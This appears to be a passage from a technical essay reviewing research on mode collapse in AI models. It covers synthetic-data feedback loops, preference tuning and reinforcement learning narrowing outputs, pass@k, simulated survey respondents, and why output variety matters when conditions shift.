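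Later work qualifies this reassurance. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data that remains, and how the size of the training set changes. Accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical assumptions about the model, and biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. The odds model has this kind of bias in every round, so accumulation only delays its collapse.

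*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) distinguishes between accumulating historical data and regularly adding new real data. A fixed archive can preserve the original photographs, but only new photographs can show that the proportions have changed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of remedies, describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and cites a proof that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough.

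Some results seem to contradict this. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one team that found collapse even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another that argues accumulation only delays it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt improvement. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. A model may settle at a stable level of error and still be worse than one that learned only from real data. When half its data is fresh, the animal model stabilises at 81% dogs, and more data in the same proportions would not bring it closer to 70%.

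Too little real data doesn't always narrow a model's output. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), each generation learned from a mixture of fresh samples and the current model's output. With 10% fresh samples, the distribution gradually spread out beyond the target as errors accumulated.

Developers also train on the output of one another's models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second learns from the first. A stable source is real data, or a model that learned from real data once and no longer changes. In the paper's example, the first model learns only from stable sources, and the second learns only from the first. Neither collapses, although the second never trains on real data directly. A third model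 learns only from itself and collapses. A fourth learns from both a stable source and the third model, and it also collapses.

A direct supply of good data is therefore not enough to prevent collapse if a model also keeps learning from another model that has lost touch with real data. Wu and colleagues prove their results for linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of real data. It is less certain whether large language models follow the same rule.

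### When people choose the cheaper source

People can choose their sources, so they might notice what is missing and look for it. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates a community of 25 people to see when this is enough to keep public knowledge from narrowing. He represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails. In each round, a person can pay for a sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper AI-generated sample from the middle of it, or do neither. The 100 most recent samples, smoothed into a curve, represent public knowledge.

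People earn more when their sample moves the public curve closer to the true one, and they use past earnings to estimate what each kind of sample is worth. If everyone neglects the tails, samples from them become more valuable, which gives people a reason to pay to sample from the whole curve again. But the AI discount and slow learning about what the samples are worth both work against this.

Two further assumptions strongly affect the result. In the default version, AI samples never fall more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which excludes over 40% of the true curve. Every ten rounds, a new generation also treats the existing public curve as representative of all there is to know and samples from it.

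Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves with no overlap:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) √∫(√p − √q)² dx

After nine generations, the distance between public beliefs and the truth was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. The abstract describes the result for the 20% discount as public beliefs "2.3 times further from the truth". This factor compares two distances in a simulation, so it doesn't mean that people would know 2.3 times less or hold 2.3 times as many false beliefs. For the 50% discount, Peterson gives a factor of 3.2, but his distances imply about 4.4.

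Without generational turnover, public knowledge lost some of its tails and then stayed stable. The progressive narrowing therefore depends on each generation mistaking the previous one's knowledge for the whole. The effect was also minimal when the AI samples covered two standard deviations on either side of the mean. The simulation shows that cheap, typical answers could narrow what a society knows under some conditions, but Peterson chose the price, the cutoff and the turnover rather than estimating them from how people use AI.

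### Whether specialisation is to blame

Some specialisation is efficient as long as conditions stay the same, but retraining makes a model specialise more than is useful even when demand has not changed. If every request names the animal and 70% ask for dogs, the animal model's average quality is 0.76 with most of its capacity on dogs and 0.71 with its capacity divided equally. A model that learns from the fourth round's output, which is 92% dogs, would spend 99% of its capacity on them, and its average quality on the same requests would fall to 0.72.

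The hunter is better off because nobody asks him for fish, and his poor fishing does him little harm while game is plentiful. An accountant can likewise neglect personal training because other people specialise in it. A widely used model must also handle requests for the rare case, and switching to another model helps only if that model specialises in something different.

Unequal feedback may be a more common cause of mode collapse than unequal skill. Preference tuning favours answers with higher rewards regardless of skill, and people repeat whatever earns them praise or makes them feel capable. In the simplest model of this, each round multiplies the odds by a constant instead of raising them to a power. After the same first step from 70% to 75%, the share rises to 79%, 83% and then 86%. Feedback can also make a rare answer dominant, whereas raising the odds to a power only enlarges an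 existing lead.

The theory of preference tuning supports the feedback account, but neither account explains why a model collapses onto one answer when others are equally easy and equally rewarded. Sinha and colleagues propose a mechanism for that case that resembles the specialisation loop, except that practice makes the more common answer even more frequent without making it better.

The Copenhagen study found that in several model families, newer models are slightly more diverse than older ones. If retraining on generated text were the dominant influence on current models, the newer ones should be less diverse. Developers may be filtering their data or adding enough human text to offset the effect of retraining, but they rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how strong that effect would be otherwise.

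## Why good individual outputs can hide the loss

Developers usually test a model by scoring its outputs one at a time and averaging the scores. This test cannot detect mode collapse, because diversity is a property of a set of outputs. If the animal model draws dogs and cats equally well, its average score is the same whether the split is 70:30, 95:5 or 100:0.

The average score can even rise as variety disappears. Suppose the model has specialised in dogs, so that its dogs score 0.92 and its cats 0.39. The average rises from 0.76 when 70% of its outputs are dogs to 0.89 when 95% are. Head-to-head comparisons also miss the loss of variety, because the judge sees only one output from each model. That is why the tuned Olmo 3 models could win almost every story comparison against their base model even though their stories were much less varied.

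*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj takes these figures from another researcher, Pandey, who also helped label Bajaj's own data, so the case illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is.

### Two approaches to the same problems

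Suppose approach A solves 60% of a set of problems, and approach B solves the other 40%. A model that always uses A succeeds 60% of the time. Giving it nine more attempts at each problem doesn't solve any more of them, because A fails on the same problems each time.

A second model picks A at random 60% of the time and B otherwise. On its first attempt it succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so a test with one attempt per problem ranks it lower. Over ten attempts it fails only if it picks the wrong approach every time:

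1 − (0.6 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.6¹⁰) = 0.998

| Chance of picking A | One attempt | Two attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 95% | 59% | 64% | 76% |
| 60% | 52% | 76% | 99.8% |

The optimal probability of picking A on each attempt depends on the number of attempts. It is 100% for one attempt, 60% for two and about 51% for ten. Training that rewards single attempts pushes the model towards always picking A, which is the right choice for a user who will only ask once.

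Slocum and colleagues give a similar example from geometry, in which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that uses both equally, preference tuning would raise the classical share to 98.3%. On a problem that needs coordinates, the chance that at least one of ten attempts uses them would then be only 16%, compared with 99.4% if the model used coordinates 40% of the time.

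Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one, for example by running a program's tests. Without a checker, the user might take a majority vote over many attempts. If each approach always gives the same answer to a given problem, the vote picks A's answer and is right 60% of the time, so the variety doesn't help.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A solution that appears in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@k with a large k also counts many problems that the model rarely solves.

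Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, using rewards from an automatic checker. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. Over tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and passed them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell, so someone tracking only pass@1 would have seen steady improvement.

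A base model might guess the right number once in a few hundred tries, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the model's correct answers to the 25 hardest questions it could solve on a school benchmark. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

Reduced randomness explains only part of the gap. When the team raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. With a KL penalty weighted at 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. The formula for the optimum does not explain this drop.

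Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models quicker to find solutions that the base model already had, but adds no new ones. A later paper, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), challenges the second claim. It tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the gains did not show in the total. The base model may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems all along, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

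The problems that drop out may be mainly those the base model rarely solves, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues. Training samples only a few attempts per problem, and Yue and colleagues used eight in their runs. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts include no success 92% of the time. The model can then converge on a wrong approach before training samples the right one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that when every attempt at a problem fails, training has no successful reasoning to reinforce.

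*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) made a stricter comparison and found smaller losses. Base models tend to write longer, less disciplined solutions, so a tight length limit cuts off more of their attempts and can create or hide a crossover. The paper allowed about 32,000 tokens, twice the limit that Yue and colleagues used in mathematics, and tested 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the training data. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed small but statistically reliable crossovers, between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss. Reinforcement learning therefore causes the loss in some models but not all, and the size of the loss in much larger commercial models is unknown.

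Pass@k can also miss a loss of variety, because it counts a problem as solved whether the model can produce one solution or ten. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that reinforcement learning reduced coverage of different kinds of solution by up to 67%. Coverage halved even on problems that the model solved at every stage of training. Token probabilities changed 11 to 16 times more before the first arithmetic operation than after it, which suggests that training mostly narrowed the choice of approach.

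A model can also solve more problems while its answers become more alike. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every k they tried. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned partly from the same teacher and lost most of its diversity. A stronger teacher can supply solutions the base model lacked, even if it supplies only one kind for each problem.

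A narrow model gains less from extra attempts, even when its individual answers are good. On a set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reasoning version solved 87.7% on the first attempt and 95.7% within 16 attempts, while the version that answers directly solved 81.2% on the first and 98.2% within 16. They saw a similar effect with majority voting. On a set of algebra problems, two models were each right about 49% of the time, but one model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Voting over 16 attempts raised the more diverse model's accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the other.

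### One answer each for many users

Most people take only one answer, but a thousand people making the same request draw a thousand samples. Slocum and colleagues asked a preference-tuned model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. In both examples they print, Dr. Amelia cares for her ailing father. Either story would satisfy the person who asked for it, and only someone who saw both would notice the repetition.

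The same pattern appears when people write with a model's help, as in several early experiments that Skobelev and colleagues summarise. Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that help from generative AI could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found less varied content in essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Anderson and colleagues found that people using ChatGPT came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people using another creativity tool, but their ideas differed less from user to user. Some of that difference might come from the other tool encouraging variety. These experiments used older chatbots, so the size of the effect may be different with current ones.

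Each writer has a good reason to accept help that improves their story, but the loss falls on whoever needs a varied collection. Suppose an editor picks the best of ten stories whose quality varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The best will be about 1.54 above average. If AI help raises the stories' average quality by 0.5 but also makes their quality rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten will be only about 1.19 above the old average. The editor therefore gets a worse story on average, although a reader who picks one at random gets a better one.

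*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares book reviews written by people with reviews written by models. The study took 742 books with ten reviews each from the website Goodreads and had several models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier marked every review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books whose reviews were all positive, measured as a positive fraction above 0.95.

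| Reviewer | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (after preference tuning) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

A favourable review of a book that divides readers is normal, so a person who requests one review has no reason to complain. But if everyone who asks gets a favourable review, the criticisms disappear. The base model was close to the human reviewers, which suggests that the loss came mainly from tuning. The models are several generations old, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer ones.

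### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person, and repeat this for a simulated population. The average of the answers can match the real average even when the model has lost most of the variation between people.

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a policy. If the model gives every simulated person the majority view of their group, support is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. The overall average is still right at 50%, but nobody disagrees with their own group anymore, and the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 100. A model that ignored the groups and answered "yes" half the time would also get the average right, but it would erase the gap.

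*Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models on a 2010 experiment about how Koreans buy instant noodles under 12 kinds of promotion. The original data were not public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The models reproduced the differences between promotions reasonably well, but they did not reproduce how much the number of packets varied from person to person or how often people bought unusually many. Asking the models to reason explicitly worsened the match to the human distribution.

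A conference abstract, *AI as Respondent*, reports similar results for ratings of fictional families. Models agreed with people on the direction and order of most effects, such as higher ratings for families that communicate well. But the variance of the models' ratings was 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people, and differences between subgroups were smaller. Lost variance matters even to a researcher who only wants an average, because the number of respondents needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance. A researcher who planned for a variance of 1.1 when the true value was 2.6 would recruit only about 42% of the people needed.

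The broadest test is *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which compared the output of 15 models with seven real surveys. It examined relationships between variables and the order of events in people's lives, as well as single answers. When the prompts gave little detail about each person, the models tended to reduce a varied population to a few simplified types.

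Researchers might still use simulated respondents to try out questions before a real survey. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) had models predict the answers to 22 candidate questions before people answered them. The models ranked the questions fairly well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71). They were worse at ranking them by how much people would disagree (0.31, below the threshold the researchers had set in advance). This makes simulated respondents less useful for finding the questions that divide people.

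Restoring the overall spread does not necessarily restore the right individual differences. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) simulated a Bank of England survey and matched the overall distribution of answers quite well by adjusting the temperature, but individual simulated people still matched their real counterparts only weakly. An accurate spread may not help with other tasks either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and found that models with more realistic responses were only slightly better at predicting an intervention's effect. Choosing models or prompts for realism sometimes made those predictions worse.

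The cause of the lost variation is also uncertain. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time to several nuanced questions, but says such findings don't show that preference tuning was responsible. A short description of a person leaves out most of what makes people differ, so a model could also produce too little variety by treating the description as enough to determine the answer.

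### When the lost variety was error

Much of a base model's variety has no value. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks evenly among ten wrong ones, so it has 3.6 effective answers. After training, it is always right and has one. Its diversity score would fall sharply, even though training removed only wrong answers.

The share of lost diversity that remains when only correct answers are compared varies by task. In Olmo 3, most of the loss remained on instructions with checkable constraints, but less than half remained on one set of short programming problems. Karouzos and colleagues found that 57% to 64% of the loss remained in mathematics, but less than 10% remained on a second programming set, where nearly all of the loss came from removing errors. That programming figure depends on how diversity is measured, though, because the reasoning model's correct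 solutions to the same problems were quite similar in program structure.

On school mathematics, the narrowing among correct answers may be larger than the measured difference. Olmo 3's base model had about 1.7 effective answers among its correct ones, and the finished models had 1.3 to 1.6. But the base model was right in only about 8.5 of 16 attempts, compared with 15 for the finished models. Larger samples usually contain more distinct answers, so having more correct attempts should have raised the finished models' counts relative to the base model's.

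Karouzos and colleagues also cite a seemingly contrary 2025 result by Shypula and colleagues, that preference-tuned models have more diversity among high-quality outputs. This can be true even if tuning makes good outputs more alike. Suppose a base model produces two good stories in 16 attempts, with different plots, and a tuned model produces 15 good stories that share four plots. The base model's good stories differ more from each other on average, but the tuned model gives the user twice as many good plots, so it is the better source of variety for someone with a fixed number of attempts.

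Quality and sameness can also increase together. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet 100 easy problems from programming competitions. The models' solutions were correct more than twice as often as the average human attempt, and they ran faster and used less memory. The team then compared only correct solutions, 20 per problem from each source. A plagiarism detector found no overlap among the human solutions to any problem, but extremely high overlap among the models' solutions. This sameness doesn't matter to a programmer who needs one working function, but it is a loss for a teacher who wants to show a class several ways to solve a problem.

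How much variety a model should have therefore depends on the task, as Jain and colleagues suggest in the title of their 2025 paper, *LLM Output Homogenization Is Task Dependent*. In fiction and on questions of value, there may be no errors to remove, so removing errors may not explain why outputs became less varied. Karouzos and colleagues cite the same paper when they point out that current methods cannot selectively preserve diversity where it is useful.

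## What collapse costs when the world changes

If one answer stays best, giving it every time does no harm to a user who asks only once. A reader of the essay about the animal model argued that collapse becomes bad in itself if the world shifts after the model has narrowed, or if the beliefs behind the narrowing were wrong to begin with. As an example of a shift, the reader described a grant-maker who had specialised in global health before animal welfare grew to 80% of the proposals.

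A distribution shift like this immediately causes more failures. A collapsed model may also take longer to recover from the shift or fail to detect it. The immediate failures are the easiest of these effects to calculate, but they give the weakest argument for variety.

### The immediate loss

Suppose again that approach A solves 60% of a model's problems, approach B solves the other 40%, and each problem gets one attempt. The problems then change, so that A solves 30% and B solves 70%. A model that always uses A then solves 30% instead of 60%. A model that uses A 60% of the time and B otherwise solves 52% before the change and 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% after it.

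The mixed model gives up 8 points if nothing changes and gains 16 if something does. If q is the chance of the shift, mixing therefore beats always using A when

16q > 8(1 − q), which means q > 1/3

The same condition applies to a shift that is certain to happen eventually. In that case, q is the share of future problems that arrive after the shift.

This looks like an argument for mixing when the future is uncertain enough, but a third policy does better (a policy is a rule for choosing among options). Once q passes 1/3, the model should always use B:

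| Policy | Before the shift | After the shift | Average if q = 1/5 | Average if q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 30% | 54% | 45% |
| A 60% of the time | 52% | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| Always B | 40% | 70% | 46% | 55% |

The average is a straight line in the probability of using A, so always using A or never using A gives the highest average. At q = 1/3 the line is flat, and every policy solves 50%.

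Someone with correct beliefs about the future would already have accounted for the chance of a shift, so they would always use the approach with the better average result. Mixing the two approaches does better than always using the worse one but not as well as always using the better one, so in this example it only protects a model whose probabilities are mistaken.

### When mixing beats the best guess

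That conclusion depends on adding up the results of separate attempts. It fails when results multiply, as they do for a gambler who reinvests all winnings. In one example, A wins each round with probability 0.6 and B wins otherwise. The gambler divides all the money between them and gets back double the stake on the winner. Betting everything on A has the highest average return, multiplying the money by 1.2 per round, but the first loss takes all of it, and the chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6%.

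The physicist John Kelly proposed a better rule in 1956, which is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth. Here that means dividing the stakes 60:40, in proportion to the probabilities. The money then typically grows by about 2% a round, and no other fixed split does better in the long run.

Kelly's rule also gives the loss from a shift in the chances. If they change to 30:70 and the gambler keeps the old stakes, the money shrinks by about 10% a round, whereas stakes of 30:70 would make it grow by about 9%. The difference in logarithmic growth, 0.18, equals the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old stakes. If the gambler's stakes had narrowed to 95:5, the divergence would be 1.50, and about three-quarters of the money would disappear in a typical round. A gambler with nothing on B would lose everything the first time B won.

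Biologists call the equivalent strategy bet-hedging. If all of a desert plant's seeds sprouted after the first rain, they would do well in most years, but one drought could end the line. Some desert annuals keep part of their seed dormant each year, which lowers the average yield but helps the line survive a drought. A population multiplies from year to year, as the gambler's money does from round to round.

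A chatbot that answers unrelated questions differs from the gambler, because a wrong answer today does not reduce the number of questions it can answer tomorrow. The argument applies better to those who rely on the chatbot, such as an investor who puts all her savings into the one plan it recommends, or a whole industry that receives the same plan.

Mixing also helps against an opponent. Someone who knows that a model always uses A can send it only problems that need B, and its success rate falls to zero. If the model picks A or B with equal probability, it solves half the problems on average, whatever the opponent sends.

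Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a more general version. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for varied actions to the usual reward:

J = E[Σ (r + αH)]

Here H is the entropy of the policy's choice at each step, and α sets the size of the bonus. They show that maximising this sum is the same as maximising the worst case over a particular set of altered rewards. In one of their examples, two options have rewards of 2 and 1, and the best policy at α = 1 takes the better option 73% of the time.

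This protects against an opponent who can cut the two rewards by c₁ and c₂, where a negative cut is an increase, as long as the average of exp(c₁) and exp(c₂) is at most 1. The opponent can cut one reward by nearly 0.69, but only by raising the other, so always taking the better option guarantees a reward of 1.31. The 73:27 policy guarantees 1.62, because the opponent's best attack leaves both options worth that much.

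Worst-case reasoning suits a spam filter because spammers look for whatever it lets through. It is less suitable when users' requests change in ordinary ways, since those users aren't looking for the model's weak points.

Variety also helps a user who can make several attempts and recognise a success. With ten attempts per problem, the model that uses A 60% of the time solves 99.8% of problems before the shift and 99.6% after it. The model that always uses A still falls from solving 60% to solving 30%.

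The remaining reason to mix is that trying B gives information about B, which affects how quickly a model can recover. This reason applies even without opponents or compounding.

### How long recovery takes

A model that learns by trial and error can't reinforce an answer until it has produced that answer. To have a 95% chance of producing an answer at least once, the model needs 29 draws if the answer's probability is 0.1, and 2,995 if it is 0.001.

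One appearance is only the start, because training must then raise the answer's probability. Take a policy with two options, and let p be the probability of B. After a shift, B earns 1 more than A. A single adjustable number, the log-odds u = log(p/(1 − p)), describes the policy. The average reward rises with u at the rate p(1 − p), so gradient ascent gives

du/dt = p(1 − p)

When B is rare, the factor p makes learning slow, since the model seldom tries B and so seldom gets the reward. Integrating from a starting probability p₀ to even odds gives the recovery time:

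T = (1 − p₀)/p₀ − p₀/(1 − p₀) + 2 log((1 − p₀)/p₀)

Now suppose that someone already knows that B is right and supplies examples of it. Supervised fine-tuning raises log p, which increases with u at the rate 1 − p. Then

du/dt = 1 − p

T = log((1 − p₀)/p₀) + (1 − 2p₀)/(1 − p₀)

Here learning is fastest when B is rare, because the examples are then furthest from what the model expects.

| Starting probability of B | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing B | Recovery from own samples | Recovery from supplied examples |
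|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1,013 | 8 |

The time units are arbitrary, so the meaningful comparisons are within each column. Reducing B from 0.1 to 0.001 makes recovery about 76 times slower when the model learns from its own samples, but only about 2.6 times slower when it learns from examples. In the A and B example, the reward gap after the shift is 0.4 instead of 1, so recovery from the model's own samples would take two and a half times as long.

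In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) give each option its own adjustable score, as Sinha and colleagues do. This halves all the recovery times and leaves their ratios the same.

How much harm collapse does when the world changes depends on whether anyone can write down the new right answer. When a tax rate changes, a developer can supply examples with the new rate, and the earlier collapse causes only a modest delay. But if a competitor's move has made a business strategy useless, nobody may know what should replace it, and a model that has nearly stopped producing alternatives will be slow to find a replacement.

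The trial-and-error case is more erratic in real training than the smooth equation suggests, because each problem gets only a few attempts. With eight attempts, B appears at least once 57% of the time if its probability is 0.1, but only 0.8% of the time if its probability is 0.001.

A third option can make recovery even slower. Mei and Osband consider options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94% on them. This resembles a model whose most likely option has just become nearly worthless. The second option starts out five times as likely as the best one, so it receives larger updates and takes over first. Ordinary gradient ascent then needs more than 7,000 steps to escape from it. An observer would see a quick improvement, then a long stretch in which the model seemed to have finished learning.

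The researchers propose a rule that gives more weight to surprising successes and less to rare failures, and it escapes much faster in this example. Their guarantee still contains a factor of 1/ε, where ε is the combined probability of all the options except the favourite. With only two options, there is no third option to remove, and the rule in its purest form is no faster than ordinary gradient ascent. The rule improves the choice among rare options, but it doesn't make the model try them more often.

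*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes how a policy can get stuck on an option that used to be best. It lists a constantly changing environment as one of the situations where this happens, and reports that the standard method needs a very large amount of experience to get unstuck.

A real network uses the same parameters for many answers, so training on one answer can raise or lower the probability of another. Mei and Osband give an example in which this sharing leads their rule to a poor policy. In a test on handwritten digits, however, a network with shared parameters still recovered faster under their rule than under the ordinary one.

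Networks can also become worse at learning for reasons unrelated to the spread of their outputs, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found it in language models with more than 100 million parameters, even when the mixture of training languages stayed constant. Larger models lost plasticity later, but size brought diminishing returns. So if a heavily tuned model recovers slowly, its narrow output may be only part of the reason.

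### When the model gets no sign of the shift

Recovery can't start until someone or something detects that conditions have changed. A model that always uses A still gets feedback on A, so collapse doesn't prevent anyone from noticing a drop in A's success rate. If that rate falls from 60% to 30%, about 22 attempts are enough to detect the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing it.

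Mode collapse hides improvements in the option a model neglects. Suppose a model chooses between A and B. A still succeeds 60% of the time, but B rises from 40% to 70%. Detecting this change takes about 22 attempts with B. A model that uses B 5% of the time needs about 440 problems to make that many attempts, and one that uses B 0.1% of the time needs about 22,000. A model that never uses B gets no evidence of the improvement, and its success rate stays at 60%.

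The grant-maker can be in the same position. If she reads only the health proposals and still finds enough good ones to spend her budget, she cannot tell from her results that most of the best proposals now concern animals. The reader who described her situation considered this the more serious danger of a shift, because by reading so narrowly she misses the evidence that would have led her to correct the mistake.

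### Exploring or checking directly

The same reader also thought that random exploration is usually the wrong response. The grant-maker can find out whether the proposals have changed by counting those about animals, without hiring animal welfare specialists at random. If she reads the titles of ten proposals chosen at random and takes six or more about animals as a sign of change, she will detect a rise in their share from 30% to 80% about 97% of the time. If nothing has changed, she will get a false alarm about 5% of the time.

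She can check directly with little effort because the proposals arrive whatever she decides to fund. Chatbot developers can likewise count the topics of incoming requests. They can also test B on fresh problems with known answers, without showing the results to users. They would need about 22 problems to detect the improvement from 40% to 70%. By comparison, using B for a random 5% of 10,000 live requests would mean 500 attempts and, if nothing had changed, about 100 additional failures.

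This test still requires a model that can use B when told to. It also requires new problems, because a model can keep a perfect score on an old test set after the right answers have changed.

Some quantities can be measured only by trying something new. A shop that has always charged £10 can't learn from its sales how many people would buy at £8, and a doctor who prescribes one drug learns little about how patients would do on another. To check directly, they have to experiment with the other option. A planned trial is often a better way to do this than random variation, because the shop can choose when to run it and how many customers to include.

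Checking can also fail because the narrowing has changed the data being checked. Animal charities may stop applying to a funder that never supports them, and a count of the proposals she receives would then make interest in animal welfare appear to have fallen. The reader's argument explicitly leaves out this effect and describes the omission as unrealistic. Surveying the charities would avoid the problem but cost more.

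A direct check also covers only what someone thought to measure. A grant-maker who counts proposals by cause, for example, will not notice that the best applicants now want loans instead of grants. Random exploration is inefficient, but it can turn up a change that nobody anticipated. Direct checks are therefore better when the likely shifts are few, visible and known in advance, and some exploration is worthwhile otherwise.

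A successful check also shortens recovery, because a developer who knows the new right answer can train the model on examples of it. In the two-option calculation, a model that starts with a probability of 0.001 on that answer then needs about 8 units of time to recover instead of 1,013.

### Robots that keep alternatives

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested the value of stored alternatives. They simulated millions of movements for a six-legged robot and stored the best gait they found for each of about 13,000 combinations of how long each leg touches the ground. When the robot detects that it has slowed down, it tries the gait with the most promising prediction, revises its predictions for similar gaits, and repeats until it finds one that works well enough.

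Across four kinds of damage, including missing legs, the robot typically adapted after 8 trials, which took about a minute. With one leg missing, it walked at 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 using a standard hand-designed gait. When the team searched the 36 control settings without the stored gaits, they found no working gait.

The undamaged robot used a single fast gait, so storing a repertoire of others did not slow it down in everyday use. Building the repertoire did take computing time. Narrow behaviour is much less of a handicap when the alternatives are still stored and something triggers a search for them. In this robot, the trigger was the loss of speed caused by damage. It would have kept its old gait if a change in the ground had merely made a different one faster.

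Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, taught simulated bodies five solutions to one task. Their method rewards a solution for being easy to tell apart from the others, but only while it earns close to the best possible reward. After a change, such as a new obstacle or a failed motor, the body tries each solution once and keeps the one that earns the most reward.

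The scores show why the favourite may be a poor guide. They come from a running task in which an unexpected force pushes on a joint, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Force | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 | Solution 4 | Solution 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | −84 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
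| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Solution 5 was best in training and stayed best under a small force, but at a force of 300 it was second worst. Solution 3 was worst in training but by far the best at 500. At 900 all five did badly. Variety helped in the middle range, where the change was large enough that the best solution from training failed but small enough that another still worked. In most of Kumar and colleagues' tests, every method they tried failed when the change was large.

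Eysenbach and Levine found a similar middle range with a single policy that acts more randomly. They trained simulated robot arms by standard and by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, then changed the task. When a new barrier blocked the usual path for pushing a puck, the standard policy almost always hit it, but the maximum-entropy policy often went around. In a peg-insertion task, they moved the hole in whichever direction hurt performance most. Both policies coped with small moves, only the maximum-entropy policy coped with moves of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones.

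When the researchers knocked the puck aside mid-attempt, only the policy with the largest entropy bonus withstood the bigger disturbances. But an entropy bonus can add randomness around one solution without producing a different one. In a simple navigation task, Kumar and colleagues found that a maximum-entropy method produced almost only straight paths to the goal, with small variations.

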